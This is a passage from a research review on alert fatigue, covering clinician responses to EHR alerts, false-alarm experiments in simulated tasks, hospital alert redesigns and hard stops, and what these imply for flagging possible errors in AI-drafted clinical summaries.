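Other reminders in the same visit mattered less. The response rate was 35% when the depression alert appeared alone and 30% when it appeared with three or more others. This difference was clear only among physicians in the two middle groups. Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians who had seen few reminders could cope with several at once, while those who had seen the most were already responding so rarely that a few more reminders made no difference.

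These results fit desensitization better than overload, and they suggest that other alerts can desensitize clinicians to a relevant one. They may also explain why Ancker and colleagues found no decline for new reminders, since a typical clinician in New York received about 1,000 reminders every 90 days, enough to be in the top group at UCLA. But the two studies conflict on the effect of additional reminders per visit. In New York, they were associated with much lower acceptance, while UCLA physicians with a similar number of reminders showed no such effect.

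Murad and colleagues also repeated the analysis, comparing each physician only with the same physician at other times, and the results barely changed. The middle half of physicians had response rates from 7% to 72%, so in a comparison between physicians, these personal differences could have looked like an effect of alerts.

Comparing physicians with themselves doesn't control for other changes over time. The researchers did not adjust for the date, so anything that made physicians lose interest in the depression alert after mid-2019 could look like an effect of the growing number of reminders. They also did not adjust for the number of patients a physician had recently seen, and a busy quarter brings more reminders and less time to respond to them. Finally, they counted a physician who treated the depression without touching the alert as not responding.

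Physicians were still more likely to respond to an alert when the patient's questionnaire score was higher, indicating more severe depression. The alert displayed the score at the top, but some physicians may have recognized severe depression without it.

### What doctors say tires them

Logs record when a doctor dismissed an alert but not why. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors from 10 Australian hospital sites. They complained about the number of alerts, but described it as a problem only when alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once.

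Some of their accounts are consistent with overload. One doctor described getting up to 10 alerts in a single encounter and struggling to tell which ones deserved attention. Another was bothered by alerts only in busy periods, when other tasks had built up. Such periods would not show up in the annual workload figures that Ancker and colleagues used. Pagers, phone calls, emails and WhatsApp messages also added to the load, but counts of on-screen alerts exclude them.

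Other accounts sound like desensitization. Doctors described reading an alert carefully the first time, then later recognizing it by its color or layout and closing it. One thought bright colors would not help for long, because after seeing an alert 20 times in a day "you just stop paying attention to it". Some broke the habit after changing roles or making a mistake, but then slipped back into it.

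Doctors sometimes failed to notice passive alerts at all, and one doctor called alerts "part of the furniture". Flags on a summary are passive too. A log would record a reader closing an alert, but it would not show that a reader had stopped noticing flags.

Doctors also learned from each other to dismiss alerts. New arrivals watched colleagues click through alerts and complain about them, and felt pressure to work quickly. A doctor could therefore dismiss alerts from the first day, before repeated exposure could have any effect.

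Alerts that matched a doctor's own duties, however, often caused no fatigue, even when the doctor disregarded most of them. One doctor was always grateful for alerts about discharge medications because a mistake could be disastrous and the doctor would be legally responsible for it. This is encouraging for summaries that a physician must sign, but less so for those that a clinician only skims before a visit.

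The interviews are limited evidence because the doctors were volunteers and Newton and colleagues did not compare their accounts with what they did. People may not notice their own habits. Many of the doctors believed they could recognize familiar alerts quickly and accurately, but the interviews can't show how often they were wrong.

### How far alerts train clinicians to dismiss them

If frequent alerts train clinicians to dismiss them, clinicians would be expected to dismiss good alerts out of a habit learned from poor ones. The UCLA study is the best evidence that this happens. The depression alert had a clear trigger and offered relevant actions, yet physicians responded to it less after they had seen many other reminders. However, nobody checked whether the patients went untreated. Of the studies described here, only the review of warfarin alerts assessed whether overrides were appropriate,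 and it examined alerts that arrived together, not habits formed over months.

It is also unclear how long such a habit lasts. None of these studies reported separately on what clinicians did once alerts became less frequent. A quick recovery in their response to alerts would suggest they had been overloaded, while a slow one would suggest they had learned to ignore alerts.

The UCLA results are a reason to count flags per clinician as well as per page. A physician who reads ten summaries a day with two flags in each would see 1,200 flags in 60 working days, well above the minimum for UCLA's top group, which was 720 reminders in 90 days. The response to flags may not fall to 20%, because checking a document before signing it is a different task from answering a reminder during a visit.

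Hospital records also make it hard to separate the effect of the number of alerts from the effect of their quality. Software that produces more alerts usually produces more irrelevant ones, and clinicians may be reacting to the irrelevance. If so, a checker could flag many statements without losing readers' attention, as long as most of its flags were right.

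## How false alarms change behaviour in controlled experiments

In an experiment, researchers can vary the number of warnings people receive separately from their precision, the share that are correct. This is rarely possible with hospital records. The researchers also know the correct response to each warning.

Most of these experiments simulate flying, driving or factory work, and the researchers usually call a warning an alarm. A false alarm is like a flag on a correct statement in a clinical summary, and a miss is like a wrong statement with no flag.

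### Alarms that people cannot check

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency of people who have experienced many false alarms to respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. The name comes from *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured the effect in 138 students, who had to respond to alarms while doing a demanding task. The alarms had a precision of 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a behaviour called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

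Probability matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone matches that rate by responding to 25 at random. About 6 of those will be true, so the person misses 19 real problems and makes the right decision about 62 or 63 times. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75 times, and responding to every alarm would catch all 25 problems. Outside alarm research, Ellerby and Tunney report in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* that people also tend to spread their choices across options even when this lowers their total reward.

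The average response rate can also hide large differences between people. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, asked 56 students to do arithmetic while inspecting containers in a simulated chemical plant. A red light meant the alarm system had classified a container as faulty, and the student had five seconds to send it back or let it pass. In every condition, the system flagged 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the precision from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty.

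At 10% precision, students responded to about 16% of alarms, which looks like probability matching. But of the 35 students with alarms at 50% precision or lower, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all. At 70% and 90% precision, most students responded to almost every alarm.

Precision clearly mattered here, because the number of alarms can't explain this pattern. The system's settings imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers at 10% precision and 73 at 90% precision, so the students who received the fewest alarms also ignored the largest share of them. The experiment doesn't rule out that the number of alarms had a separate effect.

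### Alarms that people can check

A clinician can check a flagged statement against the patient's record. Manzey and colleagues tested a similar situation by letting another 80 students open an image that always showed whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alarms had a precision of 10% or 30%, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second part of the experiment. Students in these groups checked most alarms, even though most checks found nothing wrong.

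Students with less precise alarms also made better decisions. Decisions after an alarm were correct 98% of the time at 10% precision but 87% at 90% precision, because students with precise alarms often sent containers back without checking them. But the checks took time, and at precisions of 50% or less, students completed about 61 arithmetic problems on average, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks.

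Manzey and colleagues then made checking harder in two experiments, each with 60 new students. Lengthening a check to about 14 seconds made little difference. Adding a third task had a larger effect. Students then ignored most alarms at 10% precision, and 3 of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response. A clinician's other work may therefore discourage checking more than the few seconds it takes to open a source note, so a hospital should test its flags on busy shifts as well as quiet ones.

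### Compliance and reliance

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance with warnings and reliance on their absence, and argued that the two should depend on different kinds of error. When an alarm sounds, it makes sense to consider how often past alarms were right, so false alarms should reduce compliance. Reliance should instead depend on how often silence has meant that nothing was wrong, so misses should reduce it. Someone who has experienced many false alarms but no misses has no reason to search for problems while the alarm is silent.

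*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this prediction with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a target centered while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The student had to press a key when the gauge moved out of its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that often went off falsely, and one had an alarm that often failed to go off when it should have.

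| Alarm | Alarms sounded | False alarms | Misses | Response time when the alarm was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 72 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose alarm often missed problems still responded immediately when it sounded, but they steered worse because they also had to watch the gauge. False alarms slowed responses to true alarms, apparently because students double-checked the gauge first. They still agreed with 93% of true alarms, compared with 35% of false ones.

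False alarms also reduced reliance, which Meyer's reasoning did not predict. The students with many false alarms could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, because the alarm never missed a problem. Yet even before any alarm in a trial, they steered worse than students with a perfect alarm or no alarm. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier seen signs of the same effect when they tracked people's eyes in a drone simulator (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Frequent false alarms drew people's gaze toward the gauges and away from their other tasks.

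Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and may make people distrust the whole system. But the students with many false alarms also heard 72 alarms instead of 40, so the extra interruptions may have disrupted their steering. The experiment shows that false alarms can do broader damage than misses, but it can't separate the effect of precision from the effect of the number of alarms.

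Other experiments have had mixed results on whether false alarms reduce reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, tested whether reliance and compliance are independent, and Manzey and colleagues cite the results as evidence that they are not. In the chemical plant experiments, however, false alarms had no clear effect on reliance. When students couldn't check containers and the alarm system rarely missed a fault, they trusted the green light whether half or nine-tenths of the alarms were false.

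Even a few misses can make people check more. In the experiment with eight-second checks, students checked almost no containers with a green light when 98% of those containers were good. When 93% were good, they checked about 40%, but only about 9% if they had a third task to do. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from several studies and found that people checked more when warnings, or the absence of warnings, became less trustworthy. Misses seemed to increase checking more than false alarms did, but the difference could be due to chance.

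### When false alarms do little harm

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, kept the number of warnings constant and varied only their precision. They showed 48 licensed drivers short dashcam clips, half of which contained a hazard such as a car pulling out. In the part of the experiment with warnings, each driver saw 200 clips and heard beeps in 100 of them. The beeps were right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other.

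The beeps did not help either group find hazards faster or more accurately. If precision determines how people respond, they should have helped the 80% group more. In an earlier experiment without false alarms, the beeps sped up responses by as much as 400 milliseconds.

Song and Wolfe suggest, following Breznitz, that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms in a session and ignore the warnings after that. Even the group with the more precise beeps heard 20 false alarms, while the simulator studies they cite in which false alarms did not reduce compliance had eight or fewer. If so, a clinician could start ignoring flags within a few summaries, even if most flags were right.

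The evidence for such a limit is weak, though, because Song and Wolfe did not test smaller numbers of false alarms. Every clip in the earlier experiment also contained a hazard, so drivers could expect one whenever they heard a beep. Drivers in the later experiment were already about 93% accurate, so the beeps could not improve their accuracy much. Clinicians are in a different position because a wrong dose in a summary can look normal until someone compares it with the record.

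In other driving studies that Song and Wolfe review, warnings helped people brake sooner even when more than 20% were false. False alarms also do less harm if drivers can see a plausible reason for them, such as a pedestrian who stops at the curb. Researchers call these "unnecessary alarms." A flag on a correct statement might similarly do less harm if it showed the passage in the record that seemed to contradict the statement.

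Some false alarms can be worthwhile if they prevent misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots watch for air traffic conflicts while doing another task. The pilots performed better on both tasks when the alerting system produced four false alarms for every miss than when it produced equal numbers of each. The best balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so the result doesn't mean that a checker should aim for four false flags per missed error.

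### The 70% cut-off

If a warning system is inaccurate enough, people do better without it. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate this threshold. Schuler reports that people performed worse with an aid than without one when it was right less than about 70% of the time. Differences in reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, so other factors also mattered. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley similarly found that aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's judgements, but one that was right 60% of the time did not.

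The 70% figure refers to all of an aid's judgements, including those where it gives no warning, so it is not a minimum precision for flags. The two measures differ greatly when errors are rare. The table uses the earlier invented example of 100 statements, 5 of them wrong.

| Threshold | Precision of flags | All judgements correct | Errors left in unflagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 97% | 2 in 96 statements |
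| 0.6 | 40% | 93% | 1 in 90 statements |
| 0.3 | 20% | 80% | 0 in 75 statements |
| No flags at all | – | 95% | 5 in 100 statements |

Overall accuracy is above the 70% cut-off at all three thresholds, even the one at which four out of five flags are false. A checker that never flags anything would also be well above it. In many experiments, about half the items contain a problem, so overall accuracy is a better measure of the alarms there than it is for a summary with few errors. A hospital should therefore compare its flagged summaries with unflagged ones instead of relying on the cut-off.

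### Trust, self-confidence and feedback

People don't always use a good aid well or ignore a poor one. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested the theory that people follow an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. They asked 80 students to judge products as good or faulty from pictures of bars. Half had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and half had one that was right 70% of the time. After practicing with the aid, half of each group still found out after each decision whether it was correct.

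The table converts the study's results to approximate accuracy, assuming that students leaned toward neither answer.

| | Aid alone | Student with aid, no feedback | Student with aid and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| Poorer aid | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Students working alone were about 81% accurate. Without feedback, the better aid didn't significantly improve their accuracy, because they overruled it too often. The poorer aid made them less accurate with or without feedback. They followed some of its advice even though they trusted it less than themselves.

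Students' self-confidence did not predict how they used the aid. Students who trusted the aid more after practicing were more likely to accept its judgement that a product was good, but no more likely to accept its judgement that one was faulty. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that students treated the aid as a teammate, taking some of its advice out of courtesy while wanting to contribute themselves.

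Clinicians who check flags learn whether the flags were right, but they rarely find out about errors in unflagged text. They might therefore come to distrust a checker that raises many false alarms while still trusting one that misses many errors.

### Rare errors are harder to find

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, asked 141 students to find a rotated letter T among similar shapes. The students' average score, the share of Ts they found minus their rate of false alarms, was 56% when half the displays contained a T and 40% when a tenth did. People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner, and students who searched longer usually did better.

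This effect is hard to prevent. Peltier and Becker describe seven attempts by other researchers, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was to insert short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also led to more false alarms.

The effect could make flags useful, because they direct clinicians to statements where errors are more common. In the invented example, 5% of all statements are wrong, compared with 40% of those flagged at a threshold of 0.6. But only about 1% of the unflagged statements are wrong, and a clinician might easily miss those errors even if they didn't assume the checker had caught everything. The size of the effect could differ for clinical summaries, because comparing a sentence with a medical record is a different task from looking for a letter.

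### Which findings should apply to clinicians

The chemical plant experiments in which participants could check alarms are the most relevant to flagged summaries. They suggest that clinicians may keep checking flags even if most are false, provided that checks are quick and the clinicians aren't too busy. Probability matching is less likely to occur with flagged summaries, because the students had no way to tell which alarms were true, whereas a clinician can look at the record and may already know the patient.

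Checks will probably be less conclusive in a hospital. The image always showed the students the right answer, but a clinician may find that one note records a drug as stopped while another still lists it. A clinician who can't settle the question after two minutes of reading may be less willing to check the next flag.

Mistakes also have different consequences. Manzey and colleagues deducted the same number of points from students for ignoring a true alarm as for acting on a false one. For a clinician, leaving a wrong dose in a summary is much worse than spending time on a false flag, which should encourage checking. Precise flags may also lead to fewer unchecked decisions than precise alarms did, because the students could send a container back with a click, while a clinician usually has to consult the record to correct a statement. However, a clinician could still easily delete a statement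 without checking it, which could remove something true.

We can learn little about desensitization from these experiments. The chemical plant sessions with eight-second checks had two parts of about 13 minutes each, and students ignored fewer alarms in the second part. Sessions this short can't show how clinicians would respond to flags after months of use. At UCLA, physicians' responses to the depression alert declined gradually over many months.

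## What happened when hospitals removed, ranked or enforced alerts

Several hospitals have changed their alerts and tracked clinicians' responses for months. These changes help test why clinicians dismiss alerts. If they do so mainly because there are too many, removing some should make them respond more often to the rest.

A higher acceptance rate after a hospital removes alerts doesn't by itself show that clinicians respond better to the ones that remain. Suppose clinicians accept 2 of 20 serious alerts and none of 80 minor ones, an overall rate of 2%. If the hospital removes the minor alerts, the rate rises to 10%, even though clinicians still accept the same two alerts. A fair test compares acceptance of the same kind of alert before and after the change.

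### Removing low-value alerts

*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a program in which Vanderbilt University Medical Center asked clinicians to review its alerts. The hospital's 419 rule-based alerts appeared about 488,000 times a week, and clinicians accepted them 1.5% of the time. In two three-month rounds in 2020, 24 participants chose alerts, looked at cases in which colleagues had overridden them, checked the clinical evidence and proposed changes.

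The participants reviewed 84 alerts, switched off 10 and modified 42. These changes cut weekly alerts by about 71,000, or 15%, after adjusting for changes in the number of unmodified alerts. One unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for more than half of the reduction.

McCoy and colleagues did not report whether clinicians then accepted more of the remaining alerts, or whether any patient was harmed because an alert was missing. The program therefore shows only that a hospital can reduce the number of alerts. Even if clinicians had accepted none of the removed alerts, removing them would have raised the acceptance rate only from 1.5% to about 1.8%.

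Machine learning could do some of this reviewing. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a program that learned from Vanderbilt users' responses to alerts in 2019 and suggested narrower criteria for showing them. The suggestions that experts approved would have removed 9.3% of alerts. The program might have found more if the hospital's reviewers had not already thought of some of the same changes.

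The 9.3% figure estimates how many alerts would disappear but doesn't measure how clinicians would respond to the rest. A program that learns from clinicians' responses could also learn from inappropriate overrides, such as the kidney-alert overrides that Nanji and colleagues found, and might then hide alerts that patients need unless the experts notice.

Commercial databases rate each drug interaction by severity, so hospitals can remove interaction alerts in bulk. Those ratings may be too high. A panel at one medical center reviewed the 201 most frequent interaction alerts and lowered the severity of 99 (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015, *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*).

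Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing intermediate-severity drug interaction alerts in January 2014. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians canceled rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. But the number of orders they canceled in response to an alert fell from about 3,300 to 2,900, because fewer orders set one off.

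Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston removed alerts after a sudden increase. In 2015 it switched from the Partners software described earlier to Epic and a commercial interaction database. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) found that interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, while acceptance fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. Many of the new alerts were less important, but clinicians also accepted a smaller share of alerts about the same drug pairs. For sildenafil with tamsulosin, the pair used as an example earlier, acceptance fell from 16.4% to 4.4%.

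In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe interaction alerts unless a user asked to see them, which halved the number of interruptive interaction alerts. The table shows acceptance before and after the changes at both hospitals. The Bayview figures cover only orders that set off a single alert, so it is clear which alert the clinician was responding to.

| Hospital and type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
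|---|---|---|
| Bayview, drug interaction | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Bayview, duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Bayview, drug allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Brigham, most severe interactions | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| Brigham, moderately severe interactions | 6.9% | 9.2% |

The near doubling in the acceptance rate for interaction alerts at Bayview may not reflect any change in clinicians' behavior. The earlier figure covers both intermediate and severe alerts, while the later one covers only severe alerts. If clinicians had accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones all along, the results would look the same.

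Bayview's duplicate-drug and allergy alerts are a better test because the hospital did not change them. If clinicians had been dismissing them mainly because of overload, acceptance should have risen, but it stayed level for one type and fell for the other. However, alerts still interrupted about one order in six, so clinicians may have remained overloaded.

The Brigham results are the best evidence here that removing alerts can raise the response to others, because they compare alerts of the same severity. But after the hospital removed roughly 60% of the interruptive interaction alerts that had come with the new software, acceptance of moderately severe alerts regained only about a tenth of what it had lost. This too was an incomplete test of overload, because clinicians still received about 28 medication alerts of all types per 100 orders, compared with 9 under the old software.

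Wright and colleagues suggest that clinicians who have stopped trusting alerts may not trust them again just because there are fewer. Neither hospital measured whether removing the alerts led to more adverse drug events.

Acceptance rose more at another hospital, from 4.9% to 15.6% among pharmacists, after it deactivated some of its interaction alerts. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling, 2022) reports these figures in a review of 60 articles, only nine of which tested the effect of a change. As at Bayview, a different mix of alerts could explain some or all of the rise. The review also found that studies disagreed on whether frequent alerts raise or lower acceptance.

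### Ranking alerts by severity

Wright and colleagues think the fall in acceptance at Brigham had more to do with how the new software presented alerts than with how many there were. The old software interrupted doctors only for the two more serious of its three severity levels. The new software, as the hospital set it up, interrupted them for all three and distinguished the levels only by color, icon and label.

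The old software also showed alerts earlier, as soon as the doctor selected a drug, and the doctor had to respond to each one separately. The new software showed all the alerts together when the doctor signed the orders, and one click could override them all. By then the doctor had done more work on the order and may have been more reluctant to change it.

The main evidence for ranking is *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), a study of 71,350 alerts from two academic hospitals. Both hospitals used the same service to check for interactions, but only one ranked its alerts.

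| Severity of interaction | Accepted where alerts were ranked | Accepted where alerts were not ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |

The hospital that ranked its alerts reached 100% for the most severe interactions because it used a hard stop, which prevented the doctor from ordering both drugs, so that figure doesn't measure attention. The difference for moderate alerts is more informative, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. That difference is also much larger than the improvement after Brigham hid its least severe alerts.

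Wright and colleagues describe these results as a change that followed the introduction of ranking, but Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals over the same year, so differences in staff or patients could explain part of the gap. Ranking also meant fewer interruptions, which a presentation slide titled *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* gives as the likely reason for the higher acceptance.

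Fewer interruptions were probably not the whole reason. Brigham also reduced interruptions by hiding its least severe alerts, but acceptance of moderately severe alerts there stayed below 10%. Ranking may work mainly by changing what the doctor has to do, and a severity label alone may have little effect. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes an outpatient study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than less severe ones.

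Clinicians seem to want this kind of ranking. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* included interviews with 15 clinicians at Brigham. One considered false positives tolerable for more serious problems, and another didn't mind a prominent alert that required a response if the safety risk was higher.

### Suppressing repeats and adding patient context

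The evidence on suppressing repeats is mostly indirect. One way to suppress them is to silence an alert for a set period after a clinician has seen it. Vanderbilt's reviewers could adjust this period, but McCoy and colleagues did not report the effect separately. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* examined a redesign at Duke that accidentally tested the reverse. It made a reminder appear far more often without increasing clicks per patient. The extra appearances seem to have been useless, so a hospital could probably remove such repeats without losing responses.

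Some repetitive alerts come from rules that don't fit ordinary practice. Bayview's software issued a duplicate-drug alert if the patient had received the same drug in the past 24 hours, even for drugs that clinicians commonly reorder more than once a day. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found a similar problem among 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a teaching hospital. Some were false because the software checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period or ignored patient information such as heart-rhythm measurements. Combinations of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for nearly half of all the alerts.

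Software can use patient information either to decide whether to show an alert or to add detail to it. Adding detail did not help in a randomized primary care trial that Bittmann and colleagues include. Clinicians accepted 16.4% of interaction alerts whether or not the alerts included the patient's potassium level. They were less likely to accept an alert that showed a high potassium level, although a high level should have made the warning more convincing. Perhaps those patients were sicker and had stronger reasons to take both drugs.

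A broader redesign at another hospital had better results. The hospital ranked and tailored the interaction alerts, changed their appearance and set a separate checking period for each drug. Prescribers were then about four times as likely to accept an alert. Recorded alerts rose from 1,087 in the eight months before the change to 2,630 in the eight months after, so a fall in the number of alerts can't explain the improvement. Because the hospital made all the changes together, the study can't show which of them worked.

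A small randomized trial also found that an alert's design can matter more than how often it appears. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared a commercial alert about prescribing beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, with a redesigned version. The redesigned alert appeared 106 times and the commercial one 59 times. Clinicians dismissed 38% of the redesigned alerts outright, compared with 71% of the commercial ones. They prescribed a beta-blocker after 15 of the redesigned alerts and none of the commercial ones.

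### Sending alerts to pharmacists

A hospital can also take alerts out of the prescriber's workflow. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts. In the studies that checked patients' charts for prescription changes, prescribers accepted about 39% of the advice in pop-up alerts and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. The only alternative that seemed to raise acceptance was adapting alerts to clinicians' roles, mainly by sending some to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber.

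Hussain and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Pharmacists can filter out irrelevant alerts, they probably word warnings more politely than a pop-up in red capitals does, and prescribers are used to taking their advice. If filtering is the main reason, the results support making alerts more precise, because filtering reduces the number of false alarms that reach prescribers even if the software produces just as many.

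The comparison is fairly weak evidence, though. Only seven of the 22 studies tested alternatives to pop-ups, and only four of those sent alerts to pharmacists. These four concerned specific tasks, such as adjusting doses for patients with kidney problems, where advice may be easier to accept. Acceptance rates based on chart searches also include changes that prescribers would have made anyway. In three studies that used both methods, these rates were about twice as high as rates based on clicks.

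A randomized trial gives stronger evidence that alerts to pharmacists can improve prescribing. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts shown when a pharmacy enters an order, describes the trial, which tested alerts based on patients' laboratory results. Among patients taking certain drugs, the drug or its dose was inappropriate in 33% of cases with the alerts and 49% with usual care.

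Using pharmacists as a second check takes a lot of work because they still have to sort through the false alarms. At the teaching hospital with the 38,409 alerts, prescribers overrode 88.2%, and pharmacists reviewed some of those overrides. The pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the cases they reviewed, but prescribers accepted 79.2% of the recommendations. For every 1,000 overrides reviewed, about 25 led to an accepted recommendation.

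### Hard stops

Hard stops are the most direct way to prevent overrides. Strom and colleagues began a randomized trial of one at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in August 2006. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the alert, which concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that greatly increases the risk of bleeding in patients who take warfarin.

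The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to either the hard stop or the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician called the pharmacy or stated that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

Clinicians who received the hard stop did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes in 57% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the other group. Compliance was highest in the first three months, then steadily declined. The 55 clinicians received 194 of these alerts, an average of between three and four each, so the volume is unlikely to have overwhelmed or desensitized them. Perhaps clinicians told each other how to get past the block, as junior doctors in Australia learned from colleagues to click through alerts.

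The hard stop also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Strom and Schinnar report that none of the four patients had an infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early. The board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to leave half of the clinicians without the hard stop.

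The trial did not establish whether the hard stop prevented any bleeding, so it is unclear whether the hard stop did more good than harm. It changed behavior far more than removing alerts did at Bayview or Brigham, but partly by blocking justified orders.

Alerts that clinicians can override may also have unintended effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Infections rose after the hospital introduced it, although the researchers considered the rate acceptable. But the review also includes a randomized trial by Bakker and colleagues in which alerts about drug interactions reduced dangerous combinations and shortened stays in intensive care.

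### Equivalents for flagged statements

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to cut the number of flags, but it is cruder than what Vanderbilt's reviewers did, since they could examine and correct the rule behind each alert. A flag depends on a score for a sentence that the checker has probably never processed before, so there is no fixed list of rules to review. A hospital could instead sort past flags by subject, such as doses, dates or family history, and stop flagging subjects in which errors are very rare or too minor to matter.

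Ranking flags by severity would require a second score, because a doubtful dose matters more than a doubtful admission date even if both are equally likely to be wrong. Colors could show the difference, as in the red, yellow and green display of AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenya. The experience at Brigham suggests colors may not be enough. A hospital might require clinicians to respond to flags on doses and allergies, and show minor flags without requiring a response.

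Repeated flags should be easy to suppress. A system that writes a new draft every morning, as Stanford's did, could flag the same correct sentence each day. Once a clinician has confirmed the sentence, the software could leave it unflagged until the sentence or the relevant part of the record changes.

Showing the relevant passage from the record beside a flag is the equivalent of adding patient context to a drug alert. It may work better than adding potassium levels did, because a reader can often tell from the passage whether a sentence is correct, while a potassium level is only one consideration in choosing a drug.

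A pharmacist could check flagged statements about drugs before the physician receives the draft. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what share of the flagged statements are wrong. A pharmacist who finds only three errors in every 100 flags could probably spend the time better elsewhere.

Hard stops are more difficult to adapt to summaries. Software could refuse a signature until the clinician responds to every flag, but this might delay a discharge summary that the patient's next doctor needs, and the clinician could still respond without checking the record. Removing a flagged sentence might delete something true, whereas blocking a prescription at least prevents the drug interaction.

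Clinicians who review flags in AI-written summaries get no real equivalent of an early warning. The old Partners software could warn a doctor as soon as the doctor selected a drug, but a checker can't assess a sentence until it is finished. Clinicians therefore see all the flags at once, with the completed draft, much as doctors using Brigham's new software saw alerts when they were ready to sign.

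## How many statements get flagged, and how many flags are right

A hospital that turns on flags needs to know how many to expect in each summary and how many will mark real errors. The earlier formula calculated precision from flag density, but flag density itself falls when a summarizer makes fewer errors. It is easier to see the effect of a better summarizer with the false-positive rate, which is the share of correct statements that the checker flags. As shares of all statements:

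right flags = sensitivity × base rate

false flags = false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

precision = right flags ÷ (right flags + false flags)

If 5% of statements are wrong, there are 19 correct statements for every wrong one. Even a checker that catches every error will produce more false flags than right ones if it flags more than 1 in 19 correct statements, or about 5%.

### Why measured error rates differ

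Asgari and colleagues found 191 unsupported sentences among 12,999 (1.47%), or about one for every 2.4 notes. GPT-4 drafted the notes from 25 primary care consultations under 18 set-ups, and two doctors compared each sentence with the transcript. The count varied widely between set-ups. One prompt produced 9 unsupported sentences in 25 notes, but the model produced 54 when it was made to break the transcript into separate facts before writing.

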